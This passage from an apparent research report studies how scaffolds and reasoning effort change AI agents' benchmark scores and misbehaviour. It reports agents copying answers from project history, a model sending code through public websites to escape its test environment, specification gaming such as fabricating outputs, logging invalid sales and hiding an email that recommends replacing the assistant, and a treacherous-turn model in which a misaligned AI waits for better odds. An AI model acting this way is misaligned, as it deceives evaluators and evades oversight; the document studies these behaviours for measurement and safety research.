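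There is very little evidence about the size of asset gains, because the people who hold such assets seldom publish. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues' finding that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. This is weak support because the data were scientific papers used to train a model further in mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of their own estimates for that model were implausibly high.

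Goemans and colleagues use the taxonomy to argue for rules that cover more than the model itself. For measurement, the taxonomy is mainly useful for showing what a developer's tests leave out. Developers can try more tokens and better scaffolds before release, but they cannot test a model with assets they don't have.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The most direct way to measure what a scaffold adds is to keep the model fixed and change the software around it. Public leaderboards allow a rough version of this comparison. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) grouped the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench, a set of 500 software problems, by model. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the best and worst scores typically differed by 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 problems across nine scaffolds. Repeat entries of the same model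 and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points, so chance and small updates explain only part of the gap between scaffolds.

The same paper estimated the effects of scaffolds and models separately, and found a range of 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models. The estimate fits the data almost perfectly, which was almost guaranteed because it uses 16 adjustable numbers to describe 20 results. Teams also choose which model and scaffold to enter, and more entries can widen the range.

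Epoch AI's essay *Why benchmarking is hard* reports smaller effects on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, also upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the upgrade as significant. Some of any jump in its scores around that date may therefore be due to the scaffold.

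*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports an experiment with predictions registered in advance. Five models attempted 139 questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked in three scaffolds, with up to three attempts per question and reasoning turned off. One scaffold was plain ReAct, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before it acted. The largest gap between scaffolds was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

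Two problems make this 28-point gap hard to interpret. A software fault caused about a fifth of Opus's attempts at the harder questions to fail in the two more structured scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes those attempts, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools, with a web browser in ReAct and a search tool and text editor in the other two. Those two scaffolds helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so the tools may matter more here than the way the scaffold divides the work.

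A scaffold that suits one model may be a poor choice for another. The results of Nadgir and colleagues show this clearly:

| Model | Developer's own scaffold | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92–97% | 51% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 100% | 82% |

CORE-Agent, which researchers built for this kind of task, gave the best result in the table with one model and the worst with another, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 used medium reasoning both in CORE-Agent and in the Codex run that scored 95%, so its much lower score in CORE-Agent cannot be explained by reasoning settings, although these varied between other runs.

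A possible cause, based on the logs, is that GPT-5.4 took 56% of its answers from images of charts in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading a chart worked well after the code had run cleanly, but it succeeded only about half the time as a fallback after the agent had abandoned the original code or given up.

Two scaffolds can earn the same score while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two runs disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that picking the right scaffold for each task would have raised the score to 100%. Part of that gain comes from having three attempts instead of one, since repeated runs in a single scaffold would also have solved some extra tasks.

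Whether the scaffold changes the ranking of models depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured agreement between scaffolds on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.85 on an older version of the tasks in the table, but 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark. Both estimates are uncertain, especially the second, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.58. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one scaffold on the web benchmark, while OpenAI's models did better in the other.

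Scaffold comparisons based on few tasks can mislead. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower on customer-service tasks after a change of scaffold. But the comparison used only fifteen tasks, and the paper estimates the noise in a single trial at 13 points.

METR found no clear difference between the time horizons it estimated with its own general scaffolds and those it estimated with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%.

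METR's explanation is that people mostly use products such as Codex and Claude Code interactively and check in on the work, whereas its test tasks have no user. Tuning these products for human users may therefore not help an agent that works alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no one could reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

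### Do stronger models gain less from scaffolds?

One expectation is that the gains from scaffolds will shrink as models improve, because developers will train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. This has already happened with written reasoning. In 2022, researchers had to prompt models to think step by step, and current frontier models do so by default. The opposite expectation is that stronger models will gain more, because a complex scaffold needs a capable model to run it.

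Some of the SWE-bench results support the first view. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compared the best available model in a basic ReAct loop with the best agent anyone had built. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and historically a new model in a basic loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since begun to narrow. AISI cautions that this could also be because the benchmark is running out of hard problems or because scaffold builders need time to catch up with new models. Epoch AI's figures show a similar pattern, with scaffolds making a larger difference for the weaker model, but they are maximum differences for just two models.

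METR's result is weak evidence that gains from scaffolds are shrinking, because the gain was already small with a much weaker model. In April 2025, METR had also found no major improvement from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Goemans and colleagues combine the two views, expecting basic tools to add less as models improve and complex systems with many tools to add more. To support the second claim, they cite an attack system that a state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. The case shows what a strong model could do in that system, but there is no comparable test with a weaker model.

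Starace's experiment is a more direct test, at least within one family of models. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Anthropic's small, medium and large models, excluding the attempts that the software fault affected.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
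| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

On the easier questions, the choice of scaffold matters less as the model gets stronger. Opus already solves most of them in a plain loop, while Haiku scored only 23% with the plan-first scaffold. On the harder questions, the strongest model has the largest gap between scaffolds. Starace had predicted that frontier models would show smaller gaps, but rejects that prediction.

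The pattern does not extend to other developers' models. On the harder questions, the gap was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither model clearly gained from the planner, actor and rater. In *FromPitch2Board*, both models tested did better with each of three scaffolds than with a memoryless one, and there was no sign that the larger model gained more.

Scaffold gains probably shrink on tasks that a model can already do in a simple loop and persist on tasks just beyond that. As models improve, they can do more of a given benchmark in a simple loop, which would produce the convergence that AISI saw even if scaffolds still helped as much as ever on harder tasks. The evidence comes mostly from one experiment that changed tools and structure together, so this explanation is far from settled.

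Both views also assume that the model runs in a simple loop with a command line. Without that loop, even a very strong model cannot rerun a study's code or repair a program by testing it. Adding an elaborate scaffold to the loop is a very different step, and training may be making that step redundant.

### Separating the scaffold from the compute

Part of the gain from a scaffold often comes from the additional tokens it uses. LATS, a tree search scaffold, made about eighty model calls for each programming problem, and Davidson and colleagues compared it with a single direct answer. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, eighty independent attempts would produce at least one correct solution 98% of the time. A fairer test would compare LATS with eighty separate attempts and some way to choose among them.

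Matching the number of tokens doesn't fully separate the effect of a scaffold from the effect of compute, because a model often needs a scaffold to use a large budget. Suppose a plain loop solves 40% of tasks with a small budget and only 42% with ten times as many tokens, because it fills its context window and stalls. A scaffold with good memory solves 41% with the small budget and 60% with the large one. The larger budget alone adds 2 points and the scaffold alone adds 1, but together they add 20. The other 17 points come from combining them, so any division of those points between scaffold and compute would be arbitrary.

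Capability curves plot success rate against token budget, so they can show the combined effect of compute and scaffold without separating the two. A better scaffold can move the whole curve to the left, so that the model reaches the same success rate with fewer tokens, or it can raise the plateau, so that the model solves tasks it would not have solved at any budget. The hundredfold savings that Gundlach and colleagues found are a leftward shift, measured in money. They also saw some evidence that certain scaffolds do best with small budgets and others with large ones. If two scaffolds' curves cross in this way, which one does better depends on the budget at which they are compared.

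More compute inside a scaffold does not always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting brought no improvement in 21 of them. A more elaborate scaffold can also use less compute than a simpler one. On Starace's harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for the planner, actor and rater scaffold, and wrote about 50% more text. The structured scaffold still recovered from errors more often, reaching a correct answer in 57% of attempts in which a tool call had failed, compared with 38% for ReAct.

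Claude Code's results with Opus 4.5 had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million to check whether the smaller budget had limited its performance. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

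## Whether a strong model run with less resembles a weaker one

Researchers can lower a new model's effort until it scores as well as a model halfway between two generations would have. It will only partly resemble that intermediate model, and how much the differences matter depends on what the researchers want to learn.

### What a stand-in has to match

The average score is the easiest thing to match. If the weaker model solves 60% of a benchmark, the strong model run with less should solve about 60% too.

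Two models with the same average score can solve different tasks. If each solves 60 of 100 tasks, they could have as few as 20 of them in common. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people and AI agents on 500 questions about collections of documents. Their overall accuracy was similar, but their agreement on individual questions was only 0.06 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AI models of similar ability agreed with one another at about 0.4 to 0.6. A good stand-in for the weaker model should agree with it about as often as two runs of the weaker model agree with each other.

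For some safety research, a stand-in would also need to match the weaker model's knowledge of the world and of itself, including its ability to tell when it is being tested and to judge its own strength. In Bostrom's argument, a misaligned AI cooperates because it has worked out that it is too weak to win. A stand-in that knows more than the weaker model, or misjudges what it can do at its reduced setting, might decide differently.

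### What an effort setting changes

At lower effort, a model writes less reasoning and, as an agent, takes fewer steps and runs fewer checks, but it keeps the facts, skills and habits it learned in training.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of their effort levels, keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same. They used 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, the 89 tasks of TerminalBench and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model had ten attempts per mathematics problem and four per science question, but only one per agent task, because agent runs are expensive.

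Turning off reasoning can hurt a model much more on some tasks than on others. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra fell from 90% to 73% on the science questions, which depend heavily on knowledge, and from 97% to 7% on the mathematics questions. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, did better on mathematics than science at low effort, scoring 78% and 65%. A researcher who used GPT-5.6-terra without reasoning to estimate the scores of a model like Inkling would be about 8 points too high on science and about 70 points too low on mathematics.

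Developers also build effort settings in different ways, as Sun and colleagues describe. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to effort keywords in the prompt. Training for Kimi K3 penalised runs that went over a token budget, and Inkling's training applied a per-token penalty that varied with the effort level. Qwen3 instead relies on software that interrupts the reasoning. At low effort, some models therefore write less because they were trained to, while software cuts others off. None of these methods is designed to reproduce an earlier or smaller model, so any resemblance is a by-product.

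### How well average scores line up

The table shows the share of TerminalBench tasks that four of the models solved. The last column is each model's highest tested setting.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39% | 49% | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 61% | 65% | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66% | 76% | 76% | 85% | 82% |
| Inkling | 43% | 32% | 29% | 36% | 37% |

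For the three GPT-5.6 models, it is easy to find settings at which a stronger and a weaker model have similar average scores. GPT-5.6-sol at low effort scores about the same as GPT-5.6-terra at its highest setting, and sol with reasoning off scores between terra at low and terra at medium. These matches are approximate because each score has a margin of error of around ten points either way.

Inkling did best with its reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 5 also solved more of the mathematics problems with reasoning off (80%) than at low effort (72%), so "none" cannot be treated as one step below "low". One possible reason is that a model with reasoning off can still write its working in the visible answer, and may write more there than it would have reasoned at low effort.

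Scores can also fall at the highest effort level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports results on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Anthropic tested Fable 5 at every effort level, and it did best at high effort rather than at the maximum, finishing with $5,680.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a similar case on FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, where the model scored highest at medium effort. Above that level, its code kept getting more correct, but it also made more small, unrequested changes, such as editing a documentation page. The benchmark fails any patch that touches files outside the task. Fable 5.1 could therefore earn the same score below medium effort, because it did too little, and above it, because it made changes outside the task.

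Developers sometimes take headline scores from an effort setting below the maximum. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* generally reports each model at its highest available effort but gives Fable 5.2's Remote Labor Index score, 41.3%, at high effort. The page gives no max-effort score for comparison, so the choice of setting could reflect the cost of the test rather than a drop in performance at max effort.

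A bigger obstacle is that a new model may outperform the weaker model it is supposed to resemble even at its lowest effort level. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 98.3% at low effort. Under similar settings, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 69.3%, so Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.7 at every effort level Anthropic tested. On FrontierCode, Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model in the comparison at any effort. *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 capabilities*, a LessWrong post, quotes advice to users that Fable 5 at low or medium often beats previous models at xhigh, the level just below max. Fable 5 always reasons, so users cannot go below low effort by turning reasoning off.

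Some older models' scores vary much more with reasoning effort. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. The model solved 51% at medium effort and 25% at low.

If a task is too easy, a model scores the same at every effort level. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two software projects at all five effort levels, though the cost of one project rose from $1.00 at low effort to $2.71 at high effort.

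### Which tasks fail

A model can fail tasks at high effort that it solves at low effort. Sun and colleagues found that when GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh on TerminalBench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models tested failed at least one task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

Much of this is probably noise, because each task was run only once per setting. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 26 of the tasks at either setting, it would on average solve six or seven of them only at the lower setting and six or seven only at the higher one. Even if effort made no difference, 13 tasks solved at only one setting would split at least as unevenly as eight to five 58% of the time.

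Sun and colleagues analysed public results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort setting. They counted a task as lost only if a model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four runs at the higher one. Losses still occurred between every pair of neighbouring settings. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained seven tasks and lost twelve between high and xhigh. But the losses were about as common as chance would produce, and Sun and colleagues do not treat them as evidence that extra effort makes particular tasks harder.

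*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 25 hard programming tasks, Opus 5 solved 17 at low effort, 18 at high and 16 at xhigh, while Sonnet 5 solved 12, 19 and 17. When the researchers reran ten tasks that had been solved at one setting but not another, six succeeded at both. The time limit may also explain some of the losses at higher effort, since all six runs that hit it were at high or xhigh. The only clear effect was Sonnet 5's improvement from low to high, which added seven tasks and lost none.

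Two runs of one model at one setting would also produce reversals like these, so the reversals aren't evidence against stand-ins. But because of them, researchers need several runs per task before they can compare patterns of failure. Sun and colleagues also compare solved tasks only within each model, so their comparison doesn't show whether a strong model at low effort fails on the same tasks as a weaker model at full effort.

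*KCSAT-ML* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It uses exam questions with known error rates for a nationwide group of people, and fits a line relating each model's error rate on a question to the human one. Without reasoning, a weak model failed often on easy and hard questions alike. With reasoning, its error rate followed the human rate much more closely, and the slope of the line for one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rose from 0.44 to 0.88. Frontier models such as GPT-5.1 showed this pattern with reasoning off. With reasoning on, their error rates were well below the human rate on questions of every difficulty.

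A frontier model without reasoning therefore has roughly the same pattern of errors as a weak model with reasoning, which is the most encouraging result for using one as a stand-in for the other. However, a fitted line shows only how errors rise with difficulty, so two models with identical lines can still fail on different questions of equal difficulty.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty explains most of the pattern. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, only 5 of the 500 questions were easy for weak models and hard for strong ones. If tasks fall along a single scale of difficulty in this way, a strong model run with less effort should fail roughly the tasks that a weaker model cannot do.

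*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a strong model run with less resembles a weaker one. It tested twelve models on commonsense questions with a misleading detail, and found that the weaker open-weight models mostly failed on the same questions. The failures of the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped least with those of other models. This is partly because the measure divides the number of shared failures by the number of questions that either model failed, so a model with 10 failures cannot score above 0.2 against a model with 50. But the paper also found that models from different developers had different blind spots. If blind spots come from training, a strong model will keep its own at every effort level, and lowering the effort will add new failures.

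The model's errors may also change with effort. Researchers looked for small programs that would reproduce gpt-oss-120b's wrong answers on the visual puzzles, in effect looking for the mistaken rule behind each one. They found such a program for 63% of the wrong answers at low effort and 54% at high effort. Errors at low effort may therefore be simpler on average, but the study did not test whether they match a weaker model's errors.

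### How the agent goes about the task

Running an agent at lower effort can reduce its final review much more than its testing. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examined 880 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 programming tasks. Between low and xhigh effort, the average number of actions rose from 31 to 54, and the share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after its last edit rose from 13% to 67%. The agent ran formal tests about five times per run at both settings.

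The most striking change in method is that GPT-5.6-sol looked up the answer more often at higher effort. SWE-Bench Pro gives an agent a real software project with a known fault. In the original version, the project's stored history can include the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that the model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. On one task, with reasoning off, the agent repaired the fault from the problem description and the code. At xhigh it did the same work, then searched the history, copied the official fix over its own and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. Both runs passed, but the xhigh run cost about five times as much.

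They then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The table shows the share of the 44 tasks solved in both versions.

| Model | Original, lowest reasoning level | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest reasoning level | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61% | 77% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39% | 84% | 48% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% | 80% | 57% | 50% |
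| Kimi K3 | 66% | 93% | 55% | 71% |

When the models could no longer access the answers, GPT-5.6-sol lost its entire gain from extra effort, and GPT-5.6-luna's gain shrank from 45 points to 9. Kimi K3 still gained 16 points, so more effort can bring real improvement on these tasks. With 44 tasks and one run each, the individual figures are rough, but all eight models scored lower at their highest effort setting than they did when they could access the answers.

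A researcher who tried to create a weaker version of GPT-5.6-sol using the original benchmark would have produced an agent that repaired software about as well but looked up the answer less often.

Turning reasoning off changes a model's method in another way. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna made an average of 21.5 model calls on tasks that it solved at every setting, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. It apparently used trial and error across calls because it couldn't reason within them. The extra calls also raised its use of input tokens. A strong model with reasoning off, used as a stand-in for a weaker one, can therefore use more compute than the same model with reasoning on.

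### Models denied written reasoning

Setting effort to "none" does not stop a model from reasoning in its answer or over a series of actions. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tried to measure what models can do without any written reasoning. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Special prompts and strict answer formats kept the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

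To get a time horizon, they needed to know how long each question takes a person. They had recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. For each model, they then fitted a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to answer a question, *b* sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and *h* is the time horizon at a 50% success rate.

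GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about 3 minutes. Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, used in a correct answer across eight attempts. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could answer questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Both figures are lower bounds, because forced short answers differ from what models trained to reason at length usually produce.

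The time horizon without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days since 2019. METR earlier estimated a doubling time of 182 days for agents that can reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because, according to Redwood, most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

If both rates held, the ratio between the two horizons would grow as

2^(*d*/182) / 2^(*d*/373) ≈ 2^(*d*/355)

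where *d* is the number of days. The distance between what a frontier model can do with and without written reasoning would thus double roughly once a year. This is a rough calculation, because METR's trend comes from software tasks and Redwood's from a much broader mix. The doubling time without reasoning is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. At the short end of that interval the distance would not grow at all, and at the long end it would double in about eight months.

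A wider range between no reasoning and full reasoning gives more intermediate levels to anyone who wants them. It also makes the bottom of the range less like any model people actually use. A model that can do a few minutes' worth of work without writing out its reasoning, and many hours' worth when it does, has a very different balance of abilities from an older model whose two horizons were close together.

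Running a model with little reasoning also carries risks. Ward and colleagues think that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough to judge whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not enough to plan a long-term bid for power. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Cutting a model's written reasoning may therefore leave it able to recognise a test while removing the text in which researchers would have noticed this.

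Models may also misjudge their own strength. Sun and colleagues showed models a description of a task and asked them to choose the lowest effort level at which they would solve it. The models' choices were not consistently better than random. A model at low effort may therefore be poor at judging how much weaker it has become. Bostrom's cautious AI, however, needs a fair estimate of its odds.

### Taking tools away

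Removing tools lowers a model's score for a different reason. In the billing example, a strong model without a command line can still suspect the right fault, plan a test to confirm it and write the repair, but it cannot run the test. A weaker model may never think of the right test, even with a command line to run it.

The system card for Mythos 5 lets readers compare that model with Mythos Preview, an older one, with and without tools for running Python code and cropping images.

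| Benchmark | Mythos 5, no tools | Mythos 5, tools | Mythos Preview, no tools | Mythos Preview, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD (rebuilding 3D parts from pictures) | 0.379 | 0.650 | 0.356 | 0.610 |
| GDP.pdf (questions on professional documents) | 72.7% | 87.6% | 70.3% | 85.4% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (locating items in screenshots) | 87.3% | 90.7% | 79.3% | 93.0% |
| ChartQAPro (questions about charts) | 71.6% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

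BenchCAD scores how well the part a model produces overlaps with the real one, and tools let the model draw its part and look at it. Without tools, Mythos 5 scores far below the older model with tools. On ChartQAPro, removing the tools lowers its score by about a point. The drop depends on how much a task needs the tool, so removing a tool does not make a model uniformly one generation weaker.

The same tool can also help one model more than another. On ScreenSpot-Pro, tools raised Mythos Preview's score by almost 14 points and Mythos 5's by about 3, which put Mythos Preview, the older model, ahead. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview lower-resolution images, so the cropping tool probably restored detail that Mythos 5 already had.

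A capable model may also find a way around a missing tool. While testing web search, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for fetching web pages could send its own code through public websites to run outside the test environment, where it could make any web request. Anthropic then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh effort still tried to look up the answer online on 68% of tasks, although the software rejected every attempt. At low effort, it mostly stopped trying, with attempts on 9% of tasks.

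Removing tools is therefore a good way to study a strong model with few opportunities, as when developers restrict what their agents can access, but a poor way to imitate a weak model.

### Where a stand-in is good enough

A model at reduced effort works reasonably well for interpolating average scores on tasks that a program can check. Researchers can run the newer of two model generations at several effort levels to estimate whether a benchmark can distinguish models between those generations, or how often a model of intermediate strength would pass it. They need tasks of medium difficulty, several runs per task and an environment without leaked answers. It also helps to test at least one real weaker model, since the lowest effort setting can still score higher than that model, and reducing effort can sometimes raise scores.

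Predicting which tasks a weaker model would fail is riskier. The exam results suggest that a strong model run with less compute will match the broad pattern of failing more often on harder questions, but it can't be relied on to reproduce the specific weaknesses of another developer's model. It is also a poor guide to how a weaker agent would work, because checking and answer retrieval change so much with effort.

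A strong model run at low effort is least reliable as a stand-in for a weaker model when the result depends on what the model knows, including about itself. The search for a phase in which models attempt deception but do it badly depends on this knowledge. If a low-effort model never attempts a clumsy deception, the reason could be that a real intermediate model wouldn't either, or that the low-effort model knows things the intermediate model would not, including what a test looks like. Snapshots saved during training would be better for this purpose, because their weights differ and they may really know less, but outside researchers rarely have access to them.

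## How misbehaviour changes with reasoning effort

A strong model run at low effort can be used to predict how a weaker misaligned model would behave only if lowering effort changes behaviour in the same way as lowering ability. Whether it does depends on the role reasoning plays in the misbehaviour.

### Habit, plan or patience

Some misbehaviour may be habitual. For example, training might make a model likely to fill in every field of a form, even when it has no information to base an answer on. Because the model does this without deliberating, reducing its reasoning doesn't stop the behaviour, and may make it more frequent if reasoning was what held the model back. A low-effort run then reveals a real tendency of the strong model, but a weaker model with a different training history may not share it.

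Misbehaviour may instead require a plan. For example, the model may have to notice that a program checks only the format of its answers, work out that an invented answer would pass, and decide to submit one. At low effort it may never get that far, so this kind of misbehaviour becomes less common. A weaker model might also miss the opportunity, so a model run at low effort works best as a stand-in for a weaker one when the misbehaviour requires a plan.

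Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) raise both of these possibilities in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, when they ask how effort might affect gaming. A third possibility is that the model may be holding back because it doubts that it would get away with the act, and it may still do so at low effort. This is an inference from Bostrom's treacherous turn, not an experimental finding.

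A small calculation shows how this could mislead researchers. Let *p* be the model's own estimate of its chance of success, *G* what it gains if it succeeds, *L* what it loses if people catch it, and *C* what it gets by continuing to cooperate. It acts only if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*, which means *p* > (*C* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* and *L* are both 10 and *C* is 2, the model tries only if it estimates its chance of success at more than 60%. Suppose that at full effort it estimates 50%, so it waits. At low effort its true chance drops to 20%, but it still waits, whether its estimate drops too or stays at 50%. A weaker model with the same 20% chance but an estimate of 70% tries and gets caught, which warns people. The stronger model at low effort gives no such warning, though it is no more likely to succeed.

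Low effort would expose a goal of this kind only if it made the model overconfident. That could happen, since Sun and colleagues found that models asked to pick their own effort level did little better than chance. However, *C* covers everything the model expects from its future, so a model that expects people to run it with larger budgets elsewhere has more to protect, even when its current budget is small.

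### Specification gaming in eight settings

The most direct evidence on effort comes from eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built to give models a chance to game their tasks.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a rating link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
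| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Programming, easy | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Programming, hard | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

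Most of these exploits are designed to take little skill, so a model with a low rate is usually unwilling to use them rather than unable. Some still involve a visible plan. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

All six models tested at both low and high effort gamed more at high effort on average, though for three of them the error bars overlap. If effort made no difference, six independent models would all show an increase only one time in 64, but these models faced the same tasks, so their results are not independent. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. With more effort, the Claude models logged invalid sales less often, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. A different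 mix of settings could have produced a flat or falling average for some models.

The two Claude models' gaming rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning. The rates fell from no reasoning to low effort, then rose towards high effort. A researcher who treats "none" as the weakest version of Claude would conclude that gaming falls or stays level as the model gets stronger, and one who starts from "low" that it rises.

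Turning reasoning on may be a different kind of change from adding more of it. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) studied agents' actions at each effort level. Agents without reasoning spent the largest share of their visible steps interpreting tool results, and this share fell on all five task sets once they had even a little reasoning. *ReasonLab* (2026) found a similar difference in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, while an eightfold increase in the reasoning budget added 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families.

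The second step is small partly because models rarely use the whole budget. In *ReasonLab*, they used 7% to 20% of a medium budget. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used a median of 18,600 reasoning tokens to write its first programs when each request was capped at 4,000 tokens, and 17,800 when the cap was 32,000. These totals cover multiple requests, and a typical turn used only about 400 tokens.

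In the gaming tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, "low" and "high" effort meant limits of 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those models seldom needed more than 2,480 tokens, the two conditions were nearly the same, and the tests would understate the effect of reasoning effort. The measured effect was strongest for OpenAI's models, which were run at OpenAI's own low and high settings. The answer-copying that Sun and colleagues saw in GPT-5.6-sol also rose steeply with this kind of effort setting.

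By comparison, reasoning effort has little effect on needless editing, a mild fault. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini was asked to fix bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. It did so 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest of four levels, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about seven points. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. These results are consistent with needless editing being a habit.

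### Gaming that comes from training

Model generations also differ in how much reinforcement learning (RL) they have had, which changing the effort setting does not alter. RL rewards a model for outputs that pass a check and strengthens whatever produced them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models in which developers had made the second model by training the first with RL on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the second model gamed more often, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% increase would take a model from gaming 10% of the time to 27%.

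In three of the pairs, only the second model reasoned at length, so the increase combines the effect of training with that of reasoning during the test. Both models in the fourth pair, from the OLMo family, write out their reasoning, so that pair comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Its increase was the smallest, at 32%, which could mean that much of the increase in the other pairs came from reasoning itself. But the first OLMo model had learned from text written by two RL-trained models and may already have picked up their habits.

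The increase was also much larger in the coding environments, where RL raised gaming by an average of 301%, than in the others, where the average was 43%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that this is because much of the training involved code. When they told frontier models not to use the exploit, gaming fell to almost nothing in the sales setting but fell much less in the programming ones, which also fits a habit acquired in training.

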